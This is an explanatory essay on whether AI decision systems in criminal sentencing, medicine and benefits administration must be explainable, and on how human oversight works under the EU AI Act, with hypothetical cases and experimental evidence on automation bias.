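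The judge also can't tell whether the score adds new evidence or repeats what he already knows. The judge in Loomis's case said that the score "reinforced" what he had concluded from the man's record and the seriousness of the crime. Northpointe's guide says that the scores rest largely on criminal history. If so, the judge may have counted the same arrests twice and taken the second count as confirmation. Rudin and colleagues suspect that COMPAS depends heavily on age and perhaps less on criminal history than people expect. In that case the score did add information, but not the information the judge thought it did. Wisconsin's corrections department has explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence, but the judge sees only a tall bar,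 not the reasons for it.

A standard warning can't help with this, because it is the same in every file. If the program is right about 65 per cent of people, it is wrong about 350 in every 1,000. The warning gives the judge a reason to trust all 1,000 scores a little less, but she can't tell from it which 350 are wrong.

There is also little reason to think that warnings change what judges do. In the report on Loomis, corrections staff had already warned that judges should not use risk scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how harsh the sentence is. The prosecutor still told the judge that the high scores were factors in determining the appropriate sentence, and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation.

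Evidence beyond this one case suggests that judges often depart from risk scores. Loudermilk Bhatia (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, a student thesis based partly on Wisconsin data, found that COMPAS risk levels may not correspond to the length of sentences. That could mean the warnings work, but judges may have departed from the scores just as often before 2016. Kentucky made risk scores compulsory before trial in 2011. Judges released more defendants at first but soon returned to their old habits, according to research by Stevenson summarised in Dnews' *Μπορούν οι αλγόριθμοι να δικάζουν;*. Judges can evidently ignore a score without being warned about it. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025), however, describes judges and parole boards as increasingly reliant on risk scores.

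Researchers could test the warnings by giving judges identical invented case files with no score, a high score, or a high score and the Wisconsin warnings. If judges who read the warnings gave nearly the same sentences as those who saw the score alone, the warnings would be failing. If their sentences matched those of judges who saw no score, the warnings would be working, but the state would be paying for a program that its judges disregarded.

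## Reliability in place of explanation

COMPAS is right about roughly two people in three, so a defendant has good reason to ask how it works. That question seems less pressing when a program is almost always right. If a hospital tested its scan program on thousands of patients and found it more accurate than every radiologist on staff, many patients would prefer its unexplained answer to a radiologist's well-explained but less accurate one. Some philosophers conclude that doctors and hospitals should ask for evidence that a program works and stop asking for an explanation of its answers.

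In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London made the best-known case for accepting reliability in place of explanation. London starts from Aristotle, who thought that "empirics", who know from experience which remedies work, often do better than people who know only the theory of health. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes involved, but doctors rarely know that much. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anybody understood how it worked. They also often treat patients who differ from those in the trials, relying on judgment that a colleague couldn't inspect.

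London adds that relying on explanations can harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, on the theory that taking out more tissue made cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed lung cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", unless those models have demonstrated benefits that make up for their extra errors.

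Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people a hospital scans have lung cancer. An opaque program finds 92 of them and a readable one finds 85, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that insists on the readable program misses seven more cancers, and it owes those seven patients a reason. This trade-off may often be smaller. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites several studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate.

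One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a drug trial shows what happens when doctors give the drug, whereas a test of a program often only compares its predictions with past records. The neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia was very accurate on the records, but acting on its predictions would probably have sent patients with asthma home. A supporter of London can fairly reply that the network needed a better test, one that covered the decisions it would lead to. But no ethics committee would approve a trial that sent these patients home, because doctors know why they are in danger. Doctors therefore need some theory to decide which tests are safe, even though theory is a poor substitute for testing.

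### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. People who see rain are justified in believing that it is raining, although few could explain how the eye works. Durán and Jongsma apply this idea to computers under the name "computational reliabilism", without trying to make programs less opaque. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, a doctor is justified in trusting the dose it gives.

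Durán and Jongsma mean more by reliability than a good test result. In a later paper that Buijsman quotes, Durán expects people to specify, code, use and maintain an algorithm with the help of "reliability indicators", such as formal methods, performance measures and the competence of experts. Buijsman illustrates the difference with a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might do well on a technical test, but experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality, so it isn't reliable in Durán and Jongsma's sense.

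Requiring a program to use sensible grounds makes the theory more plausible, but it also brings back some of the need for explanation. Experts can reject the face program because they know it has only faces to go on. They would also reject a scan program if they knew that it responded to the make of the scanner. With an opaque network, they know which images went in but not which features raised the score. The requirement is therefore hardest to apply to the programs that the theory is supposed to let doctors trust.

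Another difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, is that any one result belongs to many groups of results, some more reliable than others. Of all the patients who got the same score as the woman with the spot on her lung, 60 per cent had cancer, but only 20 per cent of those with old pneumonia scars did. Reliabilism alone doesn't tell her doctor which figure to use. The narrower group seems the natural choice, but a hospital has less evidence about it. If a program is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, its true accuracy is probably within two percentage points of 90 per cent. If only 20 of those patients have scars and the program is right about 18 of them, the margin of error for them is about 13 points.

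Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. A program might reliably predict that a patient has a one in ten chance of surviving another year with chemotherapy. The doctor may be right to believe it, but the patient has to decide whether that chance is worth the sickness. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, discuss reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

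### One rule for people and another for machines

In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords took nearly the opposite view to London's. It said nobody should deploy AI that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if that delayed its use. Zerilli and colleagues objected the following year that such rules hold machines to a higher standard than people.

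Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and dispute only the form it should take. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by the design of a mechanism, and by beliefs and desires. A judge explaining why she refused bail mentions a few facts and what she was trying to achieve, and nobody asks how her neurons produced the decision. She may even be wrong about her own motives, since people often make up reasons afterwards and believe them. A regulator who insists on tracing a network's internal workings wants an explanation by design, which no court demands of a judge. Zerilli and colleagues fear that this stricter rule will keep the best programs out of medicine and law, where they could do the most good.

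Ross (2022) reports in *AI and the expert* that Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that there may be a double standard but think the stricter rules for AI are appropriate. One argument for their position is that a careless radiologist makes mistakes in one hospital, while a program sold to 500 hospitals repeats the same mistake in all of them, so checking the program's grounds deserves much more effort. Human mistakes are also easier to foresee than a program's. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which classified the full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway.

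The complaint about double standards could also justify asking more of people. If trust depends on a tested record, patients could reasonably ask for their radiologist's error rate, which few see.

Ross suggests comparing opaque AI with specialists instead of ordinary people. A patient would need years of training to follow an oncologist's reasoning in full, but it is still sensible to defer to her, because licensing bodies and examining boards check that oncologists are competent. On this view people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so other signs can replace it. Ross adapts conditions for deferring to experts that the philosopher John Hardwig set out in 1985. Where a decision could seriously affect people's welfare, Ross would accept an opaque system if:

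- neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale intended for the system;
- no transparent model could practically do it;
- nobody can explain the system satisfactorily in the time available.

These conditions exclude many uses of opaque AI. COMPAS fails because a formula using only a person's age and previous convictions predicts reoffending just as well. The woman's hospital would probably fail too, because its radiologists already read the same number of scans without the program. A national screening scheme with far too few radiologists might pass.

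An oncologist's reasoning is opaque to her patients, but other oncologists can follow it, tell a careful argument from a lucky guess, and testify against her if she is incompetent. If nobody can follow a program's reasoning, an examining board can test only its answers. A medical school that graded only answers would find out which students were usually right, but it might pass a student who had merely learned to spot patterns in the exam questions.

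### A justification instead of an explanation

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that institutions should justify AI decisions instead of explaining them. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood to find out whether he has a blood-borne disease, because he knows the blood service will test it. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

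They compare an AI decision to a trial judge's ruling. An American appeals judge usually assesses the reasons in the written decision and doesn't ask what actually led the trial judge to it. Suppose a program puts a patient called Tom near the end of the queue for a kidney. He similarly needs to know whether his place is defensible, given how much he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, and what a fair system would ignore, such as his race. Understanding the program wouldn't be enough. If a readable program gave lower priority to anyone who drove a red sports car, Tom would trust it less once he understood it.

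Savulescu has also defended a version of this idea in which a second program writes the justification. A doctor might favour chemotherapy for a man with advanced cancer, while the first program recommends palliative care, partly because of the man's ethnicity. He might well reject the advice if he learned this, but it suits him. Chemotherapy would give him mouth ulcers and take away his appetite, and he sees little point in living if he can't share meals with his community. His doctor had overlooked this, and a good justification would make both of them aware of it. It would help him decide well without describing how the first program reached its answer.

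A sound justification can accompany an unfair procedure. Suppose a bank's program refuses Black applicants with credit scores below 720 and white applicants with scores below 660. Either cut-off would be reasonable if it applied to everyone. A Black applicant with a score of 680 gets a letter saying that the bank requires 720, which sounds reasonable. Only someone who compares many decisions will notice the discrimination. Defenders of justifiability accept this and recommend regular audits, which they think a transparent program would need too. They may be right, since even a transparent program can discriminate through names and postcodes without using race as an input. But then the audit, rather than the letter, protects the applicant from discrimination.

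Justification also needs facts that somebody can check without the program. Tom's doctors can find out how ill he is. The woman should have a biopsy if she probably has cancer, but the main evidence that she does is the program's score, so justifying her biopsy requires knowing how reliable the program is.

"Justifiability" does have the advantage of being a separate word from "explanation". A patient told that the hospital can justify a decision but can't explain it learns that somebody has judged the decision right and that nobody knows what produced it. If the hospital called the justification an explanation, the patient would not learn the second fact.

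### Explanations that are only roughly true

Other philosophers keep the word "explanation" but accept less exact accounts. A widely used method called LIME fits a simple formula to a program's behaviour around a single case. Suppose a program scores a spot on the lung by squaring its width in millimetres, up to 100 points for 10 millimetres. A 6-millimetre spot scores 36, and around that width each extra millimetre adds about 12 points, so a straight-line explanation of that patient's score would be 36 + 12 × (width − 6).

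| Width of the spot | Program's score | Score according to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 4 | −12 |
| 5 mm | 25 | 24 |
| 6 mm | 36 | 36 |
| 7 mm | 49 | 48 |
| 10 mm | 100 | 84 |

The explanation is nearly right between 5 and 7 millimetres and absurd at 2. A patient with a 3-millimetre spot would get a different explanation, in which each millimetre adds 6 points. Babic and colleagues make the general point that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. They raise a similar objection to SHAP, another popular method, which divides a score among the inputs according to how much each added to it. A real program has thousands of inputs, so nobody can draw the curve and see where the explanation stops working.

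Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that scientists have always learned from simplified models they know to be inaccurate in places, and that an approximate explanation can give real understanding if people state its limits and test it. For example, if a method suggests that a program responds to ragged edges, doctors can check whether ragged spots are more often cancerous, and learn something about cancer even if the method described the program imperfectly. Andrés Páez argued in 2019 that explainable AI should aim to help users understand, which does not require literally true explanations. Will Fleisher compared simplified accounts of AI to the idealised models of science in 2022. Some researchers in computing education have suggested revising the concept of explanation so that it might include approximate accounts, statements of what would have changed a decision,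 and audits.

Oh defends explanation methods that help scientists make discoveries, but excludes any that do no better than assigning importance to features at random. Oh says many popular methods fail that test. A scientist who follows a false lead can run another experiment, but a patient may already have had a needle put into her chest. A hospital should therefore test an explanation before showing it to patients. It could alter 200 scans slightly and check whether the explanation predicts if each score will rise or fall. If 190 predictions are correct, the hospital can honestly call it an approximate explanation for scans of that kind, but 100 correct predictions would be no better than chance.

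Counting audits as explanations is a much bigger change, because an audit can establish that a program is accurate and fair even if nobody knows why it gave a particular score. The word "audited" already describes such a program correctly, so there is little to gain from calling its score "explained".

### An accurate program in a doctor's hands

Ethicists remain divided over whether AI that supports medical decisions must be explainable. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) reviewed the debate in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, selecting 44 papers that took a position from 1,662 search results. Seventeen papers held that such systems must be explainable and offered nine kinds of argument, while 27 rejected a general requirement and offered 11. In 14 papers the amount of explanation required depended on the context, and in 30 it did not. Neither view is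 marginal, but the count does not show which is right. All 44 papers were philosophical discussions, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes the deadlock partly to a lack of data.

Buijsman uses experiments to challenge London's assumption that a more accurate program leads to better results for patients. In most hospitals a doctor sees the program's answer and then decides, so the patient's outcome depends on what the doctor does when her judgment differs from the program's answer.

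Suppose a doctor working alone would read 800 of 1,000 scans correctly, and a program would read 900 correctly. They are both right on 740 scans and both wrong on 40. They disagree on the other 220, and the program is right on 160 of those. If the doctor always follows the program, she gets 900 right. If she could tell each time which of them was right, she would get 960. But if she keeps her own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements, regardless of which of them is right, she gets only about 828, and most of the program's advantage is lost.

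The 72 per cent comes from an experiment that Buijsman describes, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They could see the answers of a program that was right 86 per cent of the time, but they mostly ignored it when it disagreed with them. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for people without the program. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applicants. Those with a program that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those with one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort when they had the better program.

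Doctors can have the same difficulty. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 American doctors and gave a random half of them access to the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it. Today's models are much better than GPT-4, but doctors would still have to learn when to follow them.

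Explanations might help doctors to judge such disagreements, but the evidence for this is thin. Buijsman reports that people have done little or no better when shown which features mattered, or what would have changed the result. They were also no better at predicting what the program would do next, so Buijsman infers that these displays didn't really explain it. In a few studies, researchers designed explanations for a particular task to make the program's answer easier to check. People then relied on the program less blindly and did better overall. These experiments establish that an accurate program isn't enough, but it is less certain that explanations would solve the problem.

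A reliabilist can accept all this and ask hospitals to test the doctor and the program together. Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm already covers how people use it. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque program still leads to better results than an explainable alternative, its results give no reason to reject it. The two sides' disagreement about results is therefore mostly about facts that a hospital could discover through such a test.

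Buijsman would still like doctors to be able to explain their final decisions, and thinks a hospital can arrange this without explaining how the program works. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and the clinic called a woman back if either reading suggested cancer. This found more cancers with less work than the usual method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Another system, built for sepsis, suggests which tests to run next, so doctors can use the results to explain their diagnosis. The hospital with the lung program could similarly use a high score to bring the woman's second scan forward from three months to one, and her doctor could then recommend a biopsy if the spot had grown. She and her doctor could both understand that reason, although waiting a month has its own risks.

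### A proof of 17 million lines

Explanations may help people catch mistakes, which makes it hard to say what else they are good for. One case in mathematics has no mistakes left to catch. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of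 the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This process is close to a reliabilist's ideal. People have to check that the few lines stating the theorem express the Riemann hypothesis, but the computer can check the rest. Someone reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need eight years to finish the original proof and about two weeks to finish the shortened one. Shortening the proof did not make the theorem more certain, but it made the argument short enough for a person to read.

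A simpler theorem shows why this matters. The product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6. We can prove this with certainty by dividing the first number by 6 and checking each possible remainder from 0 to 5. Another proof observes that among three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. This proof makes the theorem no more certain, but we can use its reasoning to answer related questions. Among four consecutive numbers, one is a multiple of 4, another is even and at least one is a multiple of 3, so their product is divisible by 24. The product of three consecutive odd numbers is never divisible by 6, because none of them is even. Someone who had only the first proof would have to start again for each of these questions.

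STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their own results. Its 2027 committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public, and the conference's list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, had 1,665 in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

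The rule partly protects reviewers' time. Most submissions do not include a computer-checked proof, so an author's inability to explain a paper also suggests that it may be wrong. But the committee objects to authors not understanding their papers, and that objection would remain even if every paper were correct. A video is weak evidence of understanding, since an author can read out an AI-written script. Answering a reviewer's unexpected question would be much harder to fake.

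### Measuring what people lose

The proofs suggest measuring epistemic loss by counting the questions that people could answer with an explanation but can't answer without one, when reliability is the same. The table does this for the woman's lung scan. Each column assumes that her doctor has only the kind of information named at the top.

| Question | Test record | Justification | Tested approximate explanation | True explanation |
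|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often are scores like hers right? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Is a biopsy a defensible choice for her? | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| What in her scan raised the score? | No | No | Roughly | Yes |
| Would another scanner change the score? | Only if someone tested it | No | Often | Yes |

No column answers every question. A true explanation doesn't reveal how often the program is right, so London is correct that a hospital needs testing. But if a hospital accepts a test record in place of an explanation, its doctors can't answer the third question, and can answer the fourth only for the scanners it has tried.

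A hospital can also measure what doctors lose when they know a program's accuracy but have no explanation of its output. Suppose it shows doctors 200 altered scans and asks whether each alteration will raise or lower the program's score. Doctors who know only the program's accuracy answer 110 correctly, and doctors who also have an explanation answer 170 correctly. Without the explanation, doctors would get 60 fewer answers right, even though the program's accuracy is unchanged. If doctors with the explanation answered only 112 correctly, it would be adding almost nothing, and the hospital should stop showing it to patients as an explanation.

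How much the loss of an explanation matters depends on what people need to do next. Doctors have used some blood tests on so many kinds of patient that few practical questions remain, so a tested record is nearly all they need. Mathematicians want to use the ideas in a proof to prove other things, so certainty alone leaves much of their work undone. A new scan program is closer to the proof than to the blood test, because doctors using it will soon meet patients, scanners and diseases that weren't in the trials. A hospital that relies on it now could record it as "tested, not explained" and keep a list of the questions about it that its doctors can't yet answer.

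## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Doctors who rely on a tested but unexplained program still have to notice when it goes wrong. The EU's AI Act will make this kind of supervision a legal duty for many of the systems it classes as high-risk, including programs that score loan applicants or rank job candidates. The Act calls the companies that develop these systems "providers", and the banks, hospitals and public offices that use them "deployers".

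Marta, an invented benefits officer, works for a city that has bought a program to detect fraud. The program gives every claimant a score from 0 to 100, and for scores above 80 it recommends suspending payments while investigators look into the case. Marta approves or rejects each recommendation. She gets 60 a day, about seven minutes for each, and her screen shows the score and the claimant's file but no reasons for the score. Pavel scores 86. She approves the suspension, he falls behind with his rent, and two months later the investigators clear him. An engineer then finds that the program raised his score because he had changed address three times in a year, while staying with relatives after a fire in his flat.

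### What the overseer must be able to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify steps for the deployer to take, or both. They must also supply the system in a form that lets its overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

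Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Marta wouldn't need to know how the program calculates a score, only that it does badly with people who have recently moved, though somebody would have to discover this first. So the law seems stricter about overseers knowing where a system fails than about their knowing how it works.

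Under the Act, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest demand, because an overseer may know that tired people approve whatever is on the screen and still do the same.

Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. An officer could easily read a score of 86 as an 86 per cent chance of fraud. If investigators find fraud in only 60 of every 100 people with such scores, she needs to know that. It is less clear whether correct interpretation includes knowing why Pavel scored 86, since there may be no tool that gives a true answer.

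Human overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. Marta has a button for this, but she has no grounds for pressing it because Pavel's file lists his addresses without mentioning the fire.

Finally, they must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar control that halts it in a safe state. The safe state is fairly obvious for a factory robot. For the fraud program, it is presumably one in which payments continue. Someone more senior than Marta would probably have the power to stop the program.

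Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. By giving Marta only seven minutes per case, her office may therefore be failing to support her, even if the software company has met all its obligations under the Act.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks can catch more errors. Suppose the system produces 100 false matches and a typical checker wrongly confirms 40 of them. If two checkers make their mistakes independently, both will confirm only about 16. If the second checker follows the first one's verdict, all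 40 get through. Even separate checks could let through close to 40 if the falsely matched people closely resemble those in the database, because both checkers would tend to make the same mistakes.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could cover many of the most important cases.

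### When the duties begin

The first of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them because the technical standards and many of the national authorities that providers need were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the new dates. Benefits decisions count as access to essential services, a category for which the duties start in December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

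| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New stand-alone systems, such as those for benefits, hiring or biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| Older systems used only by private organisations | Only after a significant design change |
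| Older systems inside the EU's large shared databases, such as those for visas and border control | 31 December 2030 |

A system counts as older if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the duties began. The company that made Marta's program could therefore sell it unchanged to a second city in 2029, and neither city would have to comply until August 2030. A private employer could keep using an old hiring program indefinitely without complying, as long as nobody significantly changes its design.

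The same amendments softened a general duty to train staff, which lawmakers thought was a burden on small firms. Organisations must now "support the development" of their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers, so the change mostly affects the people around them, such as the manager who set the caseload at 60 a day.

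### Overseers in experiments

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, says that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Experiments suggest that lack of time is only part of the problem.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from a program. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory program as a fair one, so their review did not prevent discrimination. Those advised by the fair program made less biased choices, though their own preferences still influenced their decisions. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead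 of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the program's advice.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an American experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, found an even stronger effect. The 528 participants chose candidates for 16 occupations. Those who had no AI advice, or neutral advice, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, so a prompt beforehand may help a little.

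Training did not protect a group of doctors in Pakistan from automation bias. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model, but for half the doctors the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. The study is small, but it bears directly on the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias, because the doctors' training should have made them aware of it.

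Unlike some studies, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. The paper reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. In the second, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, overseers can improve, but this improvement came only after a scandal and may fade.

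People also reject AI recommendations they should accept. The participants who tried to spot fake hotel reviews mostly ignored a program that was usually right. This is one reason a program's accuracy is a poor guide to the results people get with it. Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, but an officer who rejected recommendations at random would also be an ineffective overseer.

None of these experiments kept people in the job for months, and daily work could make them better or worse at it. Marta might learn which kinds of case go wrong if somebody told her how her decisions turned out. But as programs improve, overseers get less practice at catching errors. If only one recommendation in 200 were wrong, Marta would meet a mistake about every three working days, and it would look just like the other cases.

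Regulators don't yet have an agreed way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a continuing challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers sufficiently understand a system's limits. The obvious statistic, how often officers reject a recommendation, is misleading. Marta's office could find out more by mixing 100 closed cases into her queue, 60 in which the program was right to suspect fraud and 40 in which it was wrong. If she approved the program's recommendation in 57 of the 60 and 38 of the 40, she would have approved 95 per cent of each group. Her 5 per cent rejection rate would look like evidence of independent thought, but her review would not separate the guilty from the innocent. If she approved 54 of the 60 and only 12 of the 40, she would spare 28 innocent people, but 6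 fraudulent claims would continue for a while.

### A check that nobody can perform

Green (2021) draws a harsher conclusion from evidence of this kind. The paper surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. As a result, the policies legitimise the use of faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their problems. They create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm these algorithms cause.

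Marta's city shows how this could happen. Councillors worry about the fraud program but approve it after the head of the benefits office assures them that a human makes every decision. When Pavel complains, the software company says its program only makes recommendations, and the office says a trained officer approved the suspension. Without Marta, the councillors might have asked how often the program was wrong. Keeping her may also help the office avoid the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions.

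One objection to Green is that Article 14 requires more than a person at a screen. It treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management, so a company can't lawfully offer Marta as a substitute for a decent program. The objection is fair as a reading of the Act, but whether it holds in practice depends on whether inspectors test overseers or only check that the office has appointed some.

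Another objection is that the alternative to a weak check may be no check at all. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* emphasises that experienced people can notice morally important facts that nobody thought to include in a training set. A machine could oversee another machine without getting tired, but it might miss the same facts. If Pavel's file had contained a letter from the fire brigade, Marta could have understood at once what it meant. But the paper also treats judgment as a finite resource and points out that a person in or on "the loop" may not be able to intervene as required. For example, nobody is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading. An office that accounted for these limits would give Marta perhaps 15 difficult cases a day, with half an hour for each, and handle the other 45 another way.

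### Making the institution answer first

Green proposes moving the main burden of oversight from individuals to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and provide evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public would then review that justification democratically, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

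Under this scheme the benefits office would have to run an experiment before buying the program. It could give its officers 400 closed cases, half with the scores and half without. If officers with the scores suspended 30 of every 100 innocent claimants, and officers without them suspended 12, the office would have to abandon the program or change how officers used it. Wisconsin, which used COMPAS before anybody had validated it for the state, would probably have failed at this stage too.

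Under this arrangement, oversight no longer means that somebody watches the system at work. If the city called this "human oversight", Pavel would naturally assume that a person had considered his case, and he might be wrong. The term "institutional oversight" avoids this. People would learn a good deal, because offices would have to measure things that they now assume. But the evidence goes out of date when the company updates the program. And if the office concluded that officers added nothing and removed them, it would lose the people most likely to notice that claimants who had recently moved kept getting high scores.

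Institutional oversight prevents harm better than Marta can, because it can stop a bad program before it harms anyone, and it makes councillors answer for what they approved. It does little for someone with an unusual history whose case a generally good program gets wrong. Pavel would still need to reach an official with the time to listen and the power to restore his payments. Democratic approval is also a weak safeguard for unpopular groups, which sometimes include people on benefits. Voters may accept 30 of every 100 suspensions being wrongful if the savings are large enough.

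### Control that follows reasons

Another proposal came out of the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners, scholars and governments largely agreed in the 2010s that such weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", but not on what that meant. Some thought NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets were enough, and others thought a person had to decide on every attack shortly before it happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, for civilian systems as well as weapons.

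Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first argue that a person can be present in a process without controlling it. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but doesn't meaningfully control the weapon. To explain what is missing, they draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may recognise that he ought to help somebody lying in the street but be unable to leave his house, so his behaviour doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to processes that run partly through machines, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

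Their "tracking" condition requires the whole system, including people and software, to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts. They borrow this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which somebody knows a thing only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Their example is a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but actually responded to snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The fraud program fails in the same way. Pavel's score would have been high if he had been cheating, but it was also high when he wasn't, because it depended on his moves. The system also has to follow changes in people's reasons. If the city decides to stop suspending payments to families with small children, the recommendations have to change too.

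The "tracing" condition requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Philosophers use the idea for cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. With complex technology, responsibility often traces back to people other than the operator. An airline pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed at their job, a crash may not be the pilot's fault. In the benefits office, responsibility might trace back past Marta to whoever set the threshold at 80.

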